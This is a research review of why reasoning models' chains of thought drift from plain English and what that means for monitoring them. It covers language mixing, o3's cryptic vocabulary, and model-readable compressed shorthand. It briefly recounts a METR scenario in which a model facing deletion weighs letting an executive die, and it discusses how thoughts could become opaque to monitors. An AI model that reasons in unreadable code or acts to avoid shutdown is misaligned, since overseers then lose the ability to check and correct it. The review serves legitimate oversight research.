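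Li and colleagues found that models mix languages more on harder problems, even after adjusting for answer length. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found that the change can be abrupt. They told models to think in the language of the question and gave them maths problems at four levels of difficulty. Between the easiest level and the next, the share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thoughts in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%, while its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. In Swahili the share fell from 89.9% to 1.9%, and accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%.

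These figures suggest that thinking in Bengali or Swahili hurt the model's performance on the easier problems. Difficulty itself may not cause the switch in language, though, because harder maths problems often contain more symbols and less prose, which gives the model fewer cues about which language to use. Use of Russian fell only from 97.1% at the easiest level to 86.7% at the hardest. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking used no Arabic in its thoughts at any level, despite the instruction.

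The best evidence that outcome rewards select for mixing comes from a small experiment by Li and colleagues. They tested checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on English maths problems. At the start, 25% of responses mixed languages, and these scored 0.44 on average, against 0.28 for the others. By step 800, 73% of responses were mixed, and they still scored higher. By step 1,800, every response was mixed. An algorithm that reinforces responses that score above their group's average would produce this pattern, through the same kind of selection as in the example of the private abbreviation.

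The published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests only 64 responses per checkpoint. At step 1,200, responses in a single language scored higher than mixed ones, but apparently only nine responses were in a single language. A quarter of the answers to English problems were mixed at the start, which is odd because larger models distilled from R1 never mixed languages on English prompts. Li and colleagues call their claim about outcome rewards preliminary because the models they compare also went through other kinds of training.

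Outcome rewards probably weaken the habit of writing in one language that models learn in supervised training, because they don't score the language of the thought. They probably also favour English wherever thinking in English produces more correct answers. Deliberately sampling thoughts in several languages can help training. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) did this and scored 1.3 points higher than the standard algorithm on a multilingual maths benchmark.

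Like an outcome reward, a predictive reward does not depend on the language of the thoughts. But the published Quiet-STaR thoughts were very unlikely to show mixing, because they come from English pages, and English prompts rarely cause a language switch in any of the larger models that Li and colleagues tested. Pages in Bengali or Swahili would be a much better test.

### Is language mixing drift?

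People who speak two languages also switch between them, often on purpose. They borrow a word the other language lacks, quote something in the original, or move to the language they know better when a subject gets difficult. Lin and Jurgens found that models, similarly, often switched when translating part of the question into a language they handle better or quoting the question in its original language. If drift means leaving ordinary human language, using an English term in a Chinese calculation is hardly drift.

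The parallel with human language switching has limits. Lin and Jurgens found that Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often produced thoughts mainly in Chinese, a mixture that few speakers of those languages would use. Shafique and Marchisio distinguish human switching, which is intentional and carries meaning, from a model switching out of a language it was told to use. Bilingual people also switch far more in speech than in writing, so it is unusual for them to write a maths solution in mixed languages.

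Language mixing barely counts as drift by Sullivan and Koller's measure. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people never mixed languages in written solutions, and that a model did so in 77.4% of its thoughts but otherwise wrote exactly as people do. Every human solution would be 0.226 times as probable under the model as among people. The divergence from human language to the model would be log(1/0.226), or about 1.49 for a whole thought, which is less than 0.001 per token over 2,093 tokens. The reverse divergence, from the model to human language, would be infinite, because the model would write things that people never write. A KL penalty that uses this reverse order, with a reference model in place of human language, would therefore be much larger for the same behaviour.

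For someone monitoring thoughts, the difference between mixing and a private code matters more than either number. A bilingual reader or a translation program can recover what a mixed thought means as long as each word keeps its usual sense. They can't do this when a thought uses "punk" to mean "child", or when a passage belongs to no human language. Lin and Jurgens' finding about fluency suggests a risk even with mixing, because a mixed thought can sound natural and still use the wrong words, and a translation would repeat the mistake.

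## Unreadable passages in released reasoning models

Besides mixing languages, some released models write passages that nobody knows how to translate. Researchers disagree about whether these passages help the models reason, and about whether outcome rewards produce them unless a developer acts to prevent it.

### The odd words of o3 and GPT-5

The "disclaim disclaim synergy" line is typical of o3, which often repeats a small set of words, including "vantage", "marinade", "illusions", "overshadow", "parted" and "watchers". In a thought about a chemistry question, it wrote "But vantage illusions parted" and "Let's marinade" between ordinary remarks about the geometry of a carbon ring. In the tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. The odd words were more common on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than in the tests for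 scheming, so they are unlikely to be a way of hiding bad intentions.

Readers can work out what some of the words mean. "Watchers" often refers to the people who oversee the model, so a monitor could use this to flag "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers" for a closer look, even though the rest of the line is unreadable.

The GPT-5 models have a milder version of the same habits. GPT-5's line "Now final code steps:" only leaves out some words. METR found similar language in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it evaluated in November 2025. In a thought about reusing existing programs without checking that they compile, the model wrote that "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". (Crates are code packages in the Rust programming language.) METR takes "code illusions" to mean solutions that may not really work, which makes sense in context, though it isn't a standard programming term.

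In another METR test, the model played an AI agent that an executive called Kyle was about to delete, and it could leave him to die. It wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops" before deciding not to let him die. The thought is alarming but readable. METR saw limited evidence that such language had become rarer since GPT-5, but it had only 81 transcripts with visible thoughts and drew no firm conclusion.

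### Jose's study of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose measured legibility across 14 models on GPQA questions, removing the answer options to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

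GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the text for illegibility. A score of 1 meant ordinary prose, 3 meant some condensed text, and anything above 5 meant the passage was difficult to monitor. For long thoughts, Jose also graded pieces of about 5,000 characters separately to see where the writing got worse.

The six Claude models stayed legible, but every other reasoning model sometimes wrote illegible thoughts and then returned to clear prose in its answer. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while the models distilled from R1 averaged about 3.3. Qwen3 is harder to interpret because its developers trained it on clean thoughts twice, once after a stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the problem to reinforcement learning.

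Legibility usually got worse as a thought went on. One R1 thought, about how many products form when a bromobenzene reacts with a strong base, begins with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out" and proceeds sensibly. Later it has "the benz Sibelius" instead of benzyne, the reaction's intermediate. Near the end it contains "Mom likes y'all base abstracts", followed by the answer, 2, among more unrelated words.

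Harder questions also produced less legible thoughts. Such questions tend to need longer thoughts, and long thoughts become less legible towards the end, but the pattern remained after Jose adjusted the scores for length.

He then used QwQ to test whether the strange text was useful. He cut each thought at the point where its score reached 6, closed it, and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, and the number of incorrect answers rose by 36%. Cutting more precisely, in pieces of 500 characters, gave similar results.

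In a separate test, he sampled 100 thoughts from QwQ for each question and found that the more legible ones did not lead to more correct answers. The average correlation was 0.061, which accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 samples per question, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.1 in either direction.

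### How both results can hold

The cutting test compares a whole thought with part of the same thought, while the sampling test compares whole thoughts with one another. Suppose QwQ answers 60% of questions correctly, whether the second half of its thought is garbled or clean. The correlation between legibility and success is then zero. But if we cut the garbled thoughts at the halfway point and make the model answer, its accuracy might fall to 28%, a relative drop of 53%, because it has done only half the work.

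On this reading, the garbled half does something the model needs, but clean English would have done it equally well. Jose drew roughly this conclusion. He thought it unlikely that the models had found a more powerful way to think, because illegible thoughts would then have worked better than legible ones.

The cutting test also has a weakness, because it removes everything after the garbling starts, including any sensible words and sometimes the conclusion. In the R1 example, the model reached its answer in the worst passage. Jose could have separated the effect of the garbling from the effect of stopping early by cutting clean thoughts at the same length and comparing the losses. Without that comparison, the 53% loss may come only from stopping early.

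### A second run of the R1 experiment

Many companies run open models such as R1 for paying customers. Jose used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to these companies, and all his R1 requests in the main experiment went to one called Targon. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), repeated the experiment with Jose's code but sent the requests to a different company, Novita.

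| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

None of the thoughts from Novita scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were merely repetitive or full of chemical notation. Both companies apparently ran R1 with its weights stored at lower precision, so lower precision alone doesn't explain the difference. Nostalgebraist thinks that Targon set the model up badly, and that a faulty setup can make R1 produce what looks like words drawn at random from its vocabulary.

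The accuracy figures support this. With about 300 answers from each host, the difference in fully correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the drop in incorrect answers is roughly three standard errors. On the questions where Targon's R1 was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He also reported feedback that his grader had given high scores to some thoughts that were legible but hard to follow. He suspects that the Qwen results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident. The cutting test and the sampling test both used QwQ, and a faulty host could also have produced both results, since randomly garbled thoughts would still be unfinished if cut short.

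Careless hosting probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek found R1-Zero's thoughts hard to read, since DeepSeek presumably ran its own model correctly. It is also an unlikely explanation for the o3 passages, which come from research in which OpenAI took part. Nostalgebraist also regards the two kinds of text as different, and describes a typical o3 thought on GPQA as "weird-but-still-legible" at first and opaque soon afterwards.

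### Could it be a useful private code?

A model might write strangely because strange text carries more information per token. This would be the most worrying explanation, since any attempt to restore English would then reduce performance. It requires that models can read text people can't, and there is now good evidence that they can.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents without regard for human readers. The prompts encouraged them to take words from any language and to replace phrases with symbols and emojis. An ordinary language model assigned the results very low probability. For Qwen3-32B, perplexity rose from 11.8 for the original passages to 220.8 for the compressed ones. It was 11.1 for an English summary. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed text than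 from the originals, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, remained highly accurate. In the best reported case, the text kept 99.5% of its usefulness at 27.9% of its original length.

They also used 214 questions about long passages to test whether models could read one another's compressed text. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Reader | Original passage | Text it compressed itself | Text compressed by GPT-5.4 |
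|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemini | 97.2% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek | 94.4% | 78.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen | 94.4% | 74.3% | 92.5% |
| Kimi | 93.0% | 68.7% | 89.3% |

GPT-5.4 has an advantage as a writer because it compressed less than the others, at least on another set of documents, where it removed about 75% of the text and Gemini removed more than 95%. But the full results also show how well different models read the same text, where the amount of compression is the same for every reader. For four of the six writers, some other model read the text better than the writer did, and Kimi was worse at reading its own text than any other model was. If the models were writing in private codes, each should be the best reader of its own text. They seem to have produced a dense shorthand that other models can also read, built from symbols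 and words they had all seen in training.

Compressed text was also only modestly better than readable English in one test. On questions about long conversations, Gemini scored 64.8% with the full record, 62.5% with the compressed text and 61.1% with an English summary of about the same length. Compressed text can be slow to read. DeepSeek's thoughts averaged 473 tokens when it answered from the original passages, 773 with GPT-5.4's compressed text and 2,493 with Kimi's.

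Zhu and colleagues elicited this writing with prompts, so their study shows that a model can write a useful shorthand, not that reward leads to one. o3's odd passages look nothing like that shorthand. Compressed text drops whatever the reader can guess, whereas o3 repeats words, as in "disclaim disclaim". A model with an efficient code would have no reason to do what o3 did when one user asked it to think about a string of its own favourite words until it had worked out their meaning. It tried initials, synonyms and a Caesar cipher, and along the way wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row.

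### Habits that the reward never removed

Jose favors the explanation that much of the odd text is vestigial. Because all the tokens in a thought share one reward, a verbal tic can become more common by appearing alongside good reasoning. Once the tic is common, the model's later tokens come to depend on it. It may cue the next step or act as filler that gives the network time to compute, even though it has no meaning.

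This account explains how odd text can be useful to a model without being better than English. It also predicts that a developer could train the habit away with little loss in performance. Removing the text doesn't distinguish this account from the private-code account, because both predict that a model adapted to odd text will do worse without it. Jose's sampling test is the most direct evidence on whether the odd text works better than plain English, but the doubts about QwQ's host apply to it.

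The repetition in o3's thoughts may come from its safety training. One of the researchers behind the o3 tests obtained a few thoughts from a version that had finished its training on tasks but had not yet had safety training. They contained odd words, such as a capitalised "Myself", and some terms had gained new meanings, but loops like "disclaim disclaim" were much rarer. OpenAI's safety training included supervised training on the thoughts themselves, and this seems to have made them harder to read, which surprised the researcher. Only a few of the thoughts from the earlier version are public.

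The loops and the single odd words may therefore need separate explanations. Hardly anyone argues that the loops are useful, but it is less clear whether the single words are. "Watchers" has a meaning, and so does "Redwood", which o3 used for the organisation it supposed was testing it (Redwood Research is a real AI safety group). Deleting these words would remove information. o3's failure to explain its own vocabulary doesn't show that the words are useless, since a model may use a word in its thoughts in a way that it can't describe when someone quotes the word back.

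### Imitation of human shorthand

A third possibility is that models with clipped thoughts are copying the way people write when they think quickly. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a useful case because DeepSeek penalised long thoughts during its training and rewarded it for keeping to one language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its thoughts start in fairly complete sentences and become terser as it drops verbs, then the spaces after commas, and shortens the animals' names.

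The abbreviations mostly don't save tokens, though they should if the model were inventing an efficient language under the length penalty. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. Writing out every word in one 92-token passage reduced it to 89 tokens. The shorthand saves letters but few tokens, as one would expect if the model learned it from human notes.

An error in the occasional Chinese supports the same conclusion. V3.2 wrote a phrase meaning "nor do I know" with a wrong final character that sounds the same as the right one, *dào*. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the error from text that people typed.

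But imitation of human notes can explain the clipped writing but not the frequent use of "marinade" and "overshadow". An abbreviation that wastes tokens also doesn't prove that the length penalty has no effect. A model that starts from human notes will try human abbreviations first, and it might find better ones with more training. The token counts show that V3.2 had made little progress toward that.

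### Claude's readable thoughts

Claude's thoughts read like ordinary prose. If reinforcement learning pushes every model away from English, this needs explaining, and there are two rival explanations.

One explanation for Claude's readable thoughts is that Anthropic's training has pushed them towards readable English, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic has reportedly acknowledged that it rewarded Claude's thoughts directly in models before Claude 4.5. It then stopped, but it still trained later models on thoughts from earlier ones, and in several recent models a fault exposed some thoughts to the program that assigns rewards. Training on the visible answers could also affect the thoughts, because the same weights write both, and an update that makes answers polite and complete may do the same to thoughts. Supporters of this explanation point out that a model under a mild length penalty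 should start to shorten "the linter is complaining" to "linter complaining", and Claude mostly doesn't.

On this view, we can learn nothing from Claude about what happens without such pressure. If the thoughts of another developer's models suddenly become more readable, that is a reason to suspect that the developer has started training those thoughts.

The other explanation is that readable English results naturally when a model starts reinforcement learning with good habits. Its supporters argue that o3, not Claude, is the exception. Thoughts from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are all much closer to English than o3's, even though some of these models are more capable than o3. R1-Zero had no supervised training on readable thoughts and, in their experience, still wrote more clearly than o3. They also note that Claude didn't become less legible when Anthropic stopped rewarding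 its thoughts. If the reward had been keeping the thoughts in English, their legibility should have dropped.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the later Claude models learned from the earlier ones' thoughts and may have inherited the effect of the old reward. This would be starting-point inertia, with a starting point that was good because of that reward. Both camps can accept this explanation, and they differ mainly over what to call it.

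Supporters of the good habits explanation fairly object that the pressure explanation can fit any observation. If a model's thoughts are odd, that counts as drift, and if they are clear, the developer must have intervened. Defenders of the pressure explanation reply that most developers don't disclose what they did to the thoughts, so clear thoughts from Gemini or Grok aren't evidence for either side. This seems right, and it applies to Claude too. Jose adds that Claude gains less from thinking than other models do, which may mean that Anthropic used less reinforcement learning on long thoughts.

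Claude shows that a model can be very capable and still think in plain English, which counts against the idea that high performance requires a private language. To find out whether thoughts stay in English when nothing in training keeps them there, a developer would need to train a strong model with no direct or inherited pressure on its thoughts and publish a random sample of them.

### What developers report

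OpenAI has made the more explicit commitments. It says it remains committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the thoughts of its frontier reasoning models, and warns that such pressure could make monitoring less reliable. The supervised safety training that o3 received seems to conflict with this commitment, unless the commitment covers only rewards. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave METR a narrower assurance that no direct training pressure had led the model to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. METR did not independently verify this.

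The February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a rare measurement of odd text. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences, so most of this is closer to language mixing than to o3's loops. They were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetition. The thoughts of OpenAI's models have therefore not become steadily cleaner, even if "disclaim disclaim" has faded.

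OpenAI planned to report monitorability and controllability in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's thoughts, and controllability is how often models followed odd writing constraints in OpenAI's tests. Larger models complied more often, and models complied less often when they thought for longer. Models often noticed in their thoughts that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

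Neither figure measures legibility. A model that can't stop writing "vantage" would score low on controllability, which OpenAI regards as good news, and a monitor might still catch its misbehaviour from a few plain words such as "watchers". Publishing how probable each release's thoughts are under an older model would show drift in form more directly.

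## Proofs and training experiments on when drift occurs

Developers rarely say how they trained their models' thoughts, so the cause of drift is easier to study through proofs and small controlled experiments. The most ambitious study so far is Sullivan and Koller's October 2026 preprint, which combines three theorems with an experiment on school maths.

### What outcome rewards and supervised training allow

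Let c be a question, T a thought and x an answer. P stands for human language and Q for the model. Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift is

LD(Q) = E[ D( P(T, x | c) ‖ Q(T, x | c) ) ],

where E is the average over questions. They assume that the vocabulary is finite, that texts have a maximum length, and that people, models and training data all give every possible text at least some tiny probability. Without that last assumption, a single human sentence that the model never writes would make the drift infinite.

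The proofs treat a training run as a sequence of models. They assume that, from one model to the next, the average reward never falls when training uses an outcome reward, and the average loss on the examples never rises in supervised fine-tuning. They place no other limit on how the model may change.

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under an outcome reward has no upper limit (Theorem 1). Their proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the thought people are least likely to write and then gives the most probable answer. They mix this model into the starting model in growing proportions. The reward cannot fall, because the hypothetical model answers at least as well as the starting one. But when it makes up 99.9% of the mixture, every other thought has a thousandth of its former probability, which adds about log 1000, or 6.9, to the drift. At 99.9999%, the increase is about 13.8,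 and it grows without limit as the proportion approaches 100%.

Under supervised fine-tuning, drift does have an upper limit (Theorem 2). If the model almost stopped writing some kind of human text, its loss on that text would become very large. The training data is assumed to give such text some probability, so the average loss would eventually rise above its starting value, which cannot happen in a supervised run as defined here. The limit depends on the starting model and the data, but not on how long training lasts.

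The limit in Theorem 2 may still be far above any drift a real model would show, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If each token of a 200-token thought were twice as probable in human language as in the data, that ratio would be 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

Neither proof describes how training moves a model. The proof of Theorem 1 allows a run to jump straight from the starting model to the strange mixture, whereas real training moves in small steps from text the model already writes. Like the relabelling argument, the theorem shows what a reward permits without showing that training will produce it.

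Theorem 1 also holds for a predictive reward. One can mix in a writer that always produces the least human-like thought and a reader that, after this thought, assigns each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Again, the average reward cannot fall, and ordinary thoughts can be made arbitrarily rare.

### Does less drift mean less reward?

Theorem 3, the one with practical consequences, shows that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher outcome reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the most probable answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. In the proof, mixing a little of this model into the best model within the cap raises the reward. The mixture must therefore break the cap, since otherwise the capped model would not have been the best. The mixture's drift is finite, so it can serve as the looser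 cap.

Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make thoughts easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks, and that it may explain why DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered R1's performance. The proof is sound, but its measure of drift has little to do with readability.

By Sullivan and Koller's definition, a model that writes only one perfect English thought for each question has infinite drift. All of its text is readable, but it gives zero probability to every other thought that people write. A model that writes each thought exactly as often as people do, and then always answers correctly, gets the maximum reward. Its drift is also infinite by this definition, even though its thoughts have not drifted at all.

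The definition allows this because drift is the sum of two parts:

LD(Q) = E[ D( P(T | c) ‖ Q(T | c) ) ] + E[ D( P(x | c, T) ‖ Q(x | c, T) ) ].

The left-hand part is the drift of the thoughts, and the right-hand part is the drift of the answers given a human thought. The left-hand part is zero in the second model. Theorem 3 would hold even if developers could keep every thought in ordinary English, because a more accurate model's answers still drift.

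A cap on drift can also lower accuracy very little. Suppose people answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same thoughts as people but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. If we count only whether answers are right or wrong, the model's drift is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. Raising its accuracy to 99.9999% brings the drift to about 1.06. A cap of 0.37 would therefore lower this model's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that some tasks probably need very little drift and that they have not established how steeply reward falls as the cap tightens.

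They anticipate the objection that the thoughts need not change and answer it with a task that people usually fail. Human thoughts about such a task are mostly wrong. They argue that if a model wrote those wrong thoughts and then gave right answers, the meaning of the thoughts must have changed.

This reply is partly persuasive. A monitor reading a wrong thought before a right answer would learn little about where the answer came from, and the trained model that used "wait" as a private cue shows that ordinary sentences can acquire a new use. But the model could also have ignored its thought and worked out the answer internally or remembered it, which would make the thought unfaithful without changing what its words mean.

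The reply also leaves out the most desirable case, in which the model writes better thoughts in plain English. Suppose people write a correct thought about a problem 1% of the time, and a trained model writes one of those same thoughts 99% of the time. Its drift is about 4.5 for the whole response, or less than 0.005 per token in a thought of 1,000 tokens. If 99% of the model's responses were instead gibberish that somehow led to the right answer, the drift would be about 4.6. The measure hardly distinguishes better reasoning in English from unreadable text, because it mostly depends on how rarely the model still writes what people usually write.

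A theorem about readable thoughts would have to cap only the left-hand part. There would then be no trade-off for an ideal model, because a model that writes human thoughts and always answers correctly has a left-hand part of zero and the highest reward. A real network may need particular thoughts to reach the right answer, and that need would create a trade-off. The theorems do not model limits on what a network can compute.

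Theorem 3 does not hold for a predictive reward. Suppose *rain* comes next in 70% of documents and *sun* in 30%. An outcome reward is highest if the model always predicts *rain*. Under a log-probability reward, a model that gives *rain* a probability of 0.99 averages −1.39, while one that gives it 0.7 averages −0.61, the highest possible. The best reader therefore gives each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency, so none gets zero. Combined with a writer that thinks exactly as people do, this reader reaches the highest possible predictive reward with a finite amount of drift. Raising the cap on drift beyond that amount does not increase the reward.

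There is also some practical evidence against treating Theorem 3 as a law of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding accuracy alone drove language consistency to zero. Adding a language-consistency term restored it with no loss of accuracy. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3 but say they intend to.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point

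More than one model can earn a high reward, and whether drift happens depends on which one training reaches. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to reach the solution closest to the starting model. Their argument begins with a procedure that samples responses from a model and keeps only the correct ones.

Suppose a model writes a correct response in ordinary English 30% of the time, a correct response in a private code 0.01% of the time, and a wrong response otherwise. Discarding the wrong responses leaves the ratio of English to code unchanged at 3,000 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, the resulting one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, with the trained model as the first argument. Here the divergence is 1.2, compared with 9.2 for a model that always answers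 correctly in the code.

They extend this result to reinforcement learning in general, but only for an idealised family of models in which any mixture of two members is also a member. Neural networks don't have this property, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

In those experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. They used a right-or-wrong reward with no KL penalty, and compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much of theirs. The best predictor of this drop in performance was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a toy task with images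 of digits, and 71% in the language models.

They then tested which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible. An algorithm that only reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved like standard reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both good and bad examples written by other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the cause is learning from the model's own text rather than punishing mistakes. It is more evidence for starting-point inertia than the toy experiments on thoughts could give.

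Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that supervised training can take a model arbitrarily far from its starting point, whereas Sullivan and Koller prove that it can't take a model arbitrarily far from human writing. These conclusions are compatible because supervised examples can pull a model a long way from its starting point while pulling it closer to human writing. Reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point, whether or not that point is close to human language. A model pretrained on human text starts fairly close, so it should usually stay close.

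A direct check on the wording of trained models supports this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained only on whether its maths answers were right. They sampled 16 responses from each model on each of two competition problems and measured the perplexity of the responses under the untrained model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the untrained model's own text, so they were at least as predictable to the untrained model as much of its own writing. But two problems is a very small sample.

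Yue and colleagues also gave the models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds the untrained models caught up and then solved more problems, about 9% more at 128 attempts in one comparison. They conclude that training had made the model's existing good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, an effect called sharpening. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports a similar result. Its algorithm matched the scores of reinforcement learning by repeatedly resampling parts of an untrained model's response, favouring text to which the model assigns high probability.

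If sharpening were the whole story, reward training would produce text that is more typical of the starting model, not less.

### The novel-task hypothesis

Sullivan and Koller accept that reinforcement learning usually finds the solution nearest to the starting model. They hypothesise that drift occurs as a side effect when no good solution is nearby and the model has to discover new behaviour to solve a task. If a working method lies far from the model's usual text, and nothing rewards the model for keeping its usual wording, the wording may change along with the method. They expect no meaningful drift when the model can already solve the task and only needs to do so more reliably.

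To test this, Sullivan and Koller took three models that had only been pretrained, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained them on the GSM8K school maths problems. The models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The problems are easy for large models but hard for models of this size, and they come with worked solutions written by people. Each model was trained separately with a right-or-wrong reward and with supervised training on the written solutions. Sullivan and Koller repeated each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all, and limited responses to 256 tokens.

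Sullivan and Koller used legibility as a proxy for drift. They cut the trained model's thought at ten evenly spaced points, keeping from none of it to nine tenths, and three small instruction-following models tried to guess the trained model's answer from the part that was kept.

The table gives accuracy on the problems and the legibility gap, which is the area under the curve of differences between the two kinds of training. A negative gap means the reward-trained model was harder to follow. The last column compares versions that Sullivan and Koller chose for their similar accuracy.

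| Model | Correct before training | After outcome reward | After supervised training | Legibility gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

After answering, untrained models go on to invent and solve further questions, so the first column counts a model as correct if either its first or its last answer was right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any. As the hypothesis predicts, only these two models' thoughts became less legible than those of their supervised versions.

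The gaps seem small. Sullivan and Koller probably counted each of the ten steps as 1 when computing the area, because an axis from 0 to 0.9 would require implausibly large differences to produce some of the other areas they report. A gap of −0.24 would then mean that readers guessed the answer about two or three percentage points less often on average.

### What the legibility gap measures

The experiment compares reward training with supervised training, not with the model before training. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate clear solutions written by people, so it should improve the model's writing. Llama's reward-trained thoughts could therefore be as readable as its untrained ones and still be less readable than those of the supervised version. Running the same test on the untrained models would have shown whether their thoughts got worse.

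The readers may also be detecting poor reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), whose design Sullivan and Koller partly followed, warns that a thought can read smoothly from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Its survey also finds that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. The readers here had 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, and the models whose thoughts they read got most of the problems wrong. Comparing versions of similar accuracy reduces this problem, but one of two equally accurate models can still make stranger mistakes.

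The position of the answer matters too. A reader can easily guess the answer from the first nine tenths of a thought if the model has already stated it by then and is summing up. If the model does its last calculation in the final sentence, cutting the last tenth removes the answer. A change in layout could therefore produce a gap without any change in language.

The printed samples are in stilted but readable English. On a problem about selling DVDs, the reward-trained Llama opens most sentences with "The number of customers" and reaches the right total in small, repetitive steps. On a problem about jewels, it turns "2 fewer than Aaron" into "2 - 25 = 23", which reverses the subtraction but gives the correct number. Gemma writes "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row and then calls the number of fish sausages the "total". Sullivan and Koller say that the drifted thoughts are not as illegible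 as those of some leading models.

The thoughts did affect the answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's thought with one it had written for another question, matched roughly for length, the probability of its original answer fell sharply, by 0.84 to 0.92 for the reward-trained Qwen models. This is evidence that the models weren't using their thoughts only as filler. It doesn't show that the stilted wording was better than the plain wording of a supervised solution, and for Llama and Gemma the supervised models were more accurate.

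The hypothesis rests on three models and one dataset. Qwen differs from the others in both general ability and familiarity with the task, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The problems were also harder for Gemma than for Llama, yet Gemma's legibility gap was smaller. Sullivan and Koller expected this, because a model that almost never gets a right answer receives little signal from the reward, so training can't change it much. That is reasonable, but it means that a task must be new but not too hard for drift to occur, and three models are too few to locate that range. A better test would train one model on several tasks of increasing difficulty and track its thoughts from the start.

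### Do different runs drift in different directions?

Sullivan and Koller also replaced the outside readers with models trained in the same way as the writer but with a different random seed. If reward training always led to the same new style, these models should have understood one another well. The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models understood one another less well than the supervised ones did, with gaps of −0.17 and −0.09. The reward-trained Qwen models understood one another better than the supervised ones did, with a gap of +0.56. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own linguistic habits, and warn that a model trained on the same task may not be a reliable monitor.

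Another explanation is that models that are better at math are also better at understanding other models' reasoning. Reward training produced weaker Llama and Gemma models than supervised training did, but stronger Qwen models, so skill alone would explain the sign of all three gaps. The gaps persisted at similar accuracy, at −0.15, −0.14 and +0.39, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. But supervised runs should understand one another more easily because they all imitate the same solutions, whereas reward-trained runs share a starting model but have no common solutions to imitate. This could make reward-trained runs less legible to one another even if none of them has moved far from ordinary English.

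The practical worry about monitors may also be overstated. In Zhu and colleagues' study of compressed text, other models often read a shorthand better than the model that wrote it. The Llama and Gemma readers were very small and had trained on little except solving these problems, so a large general model would probably read their stilted sentences easily.

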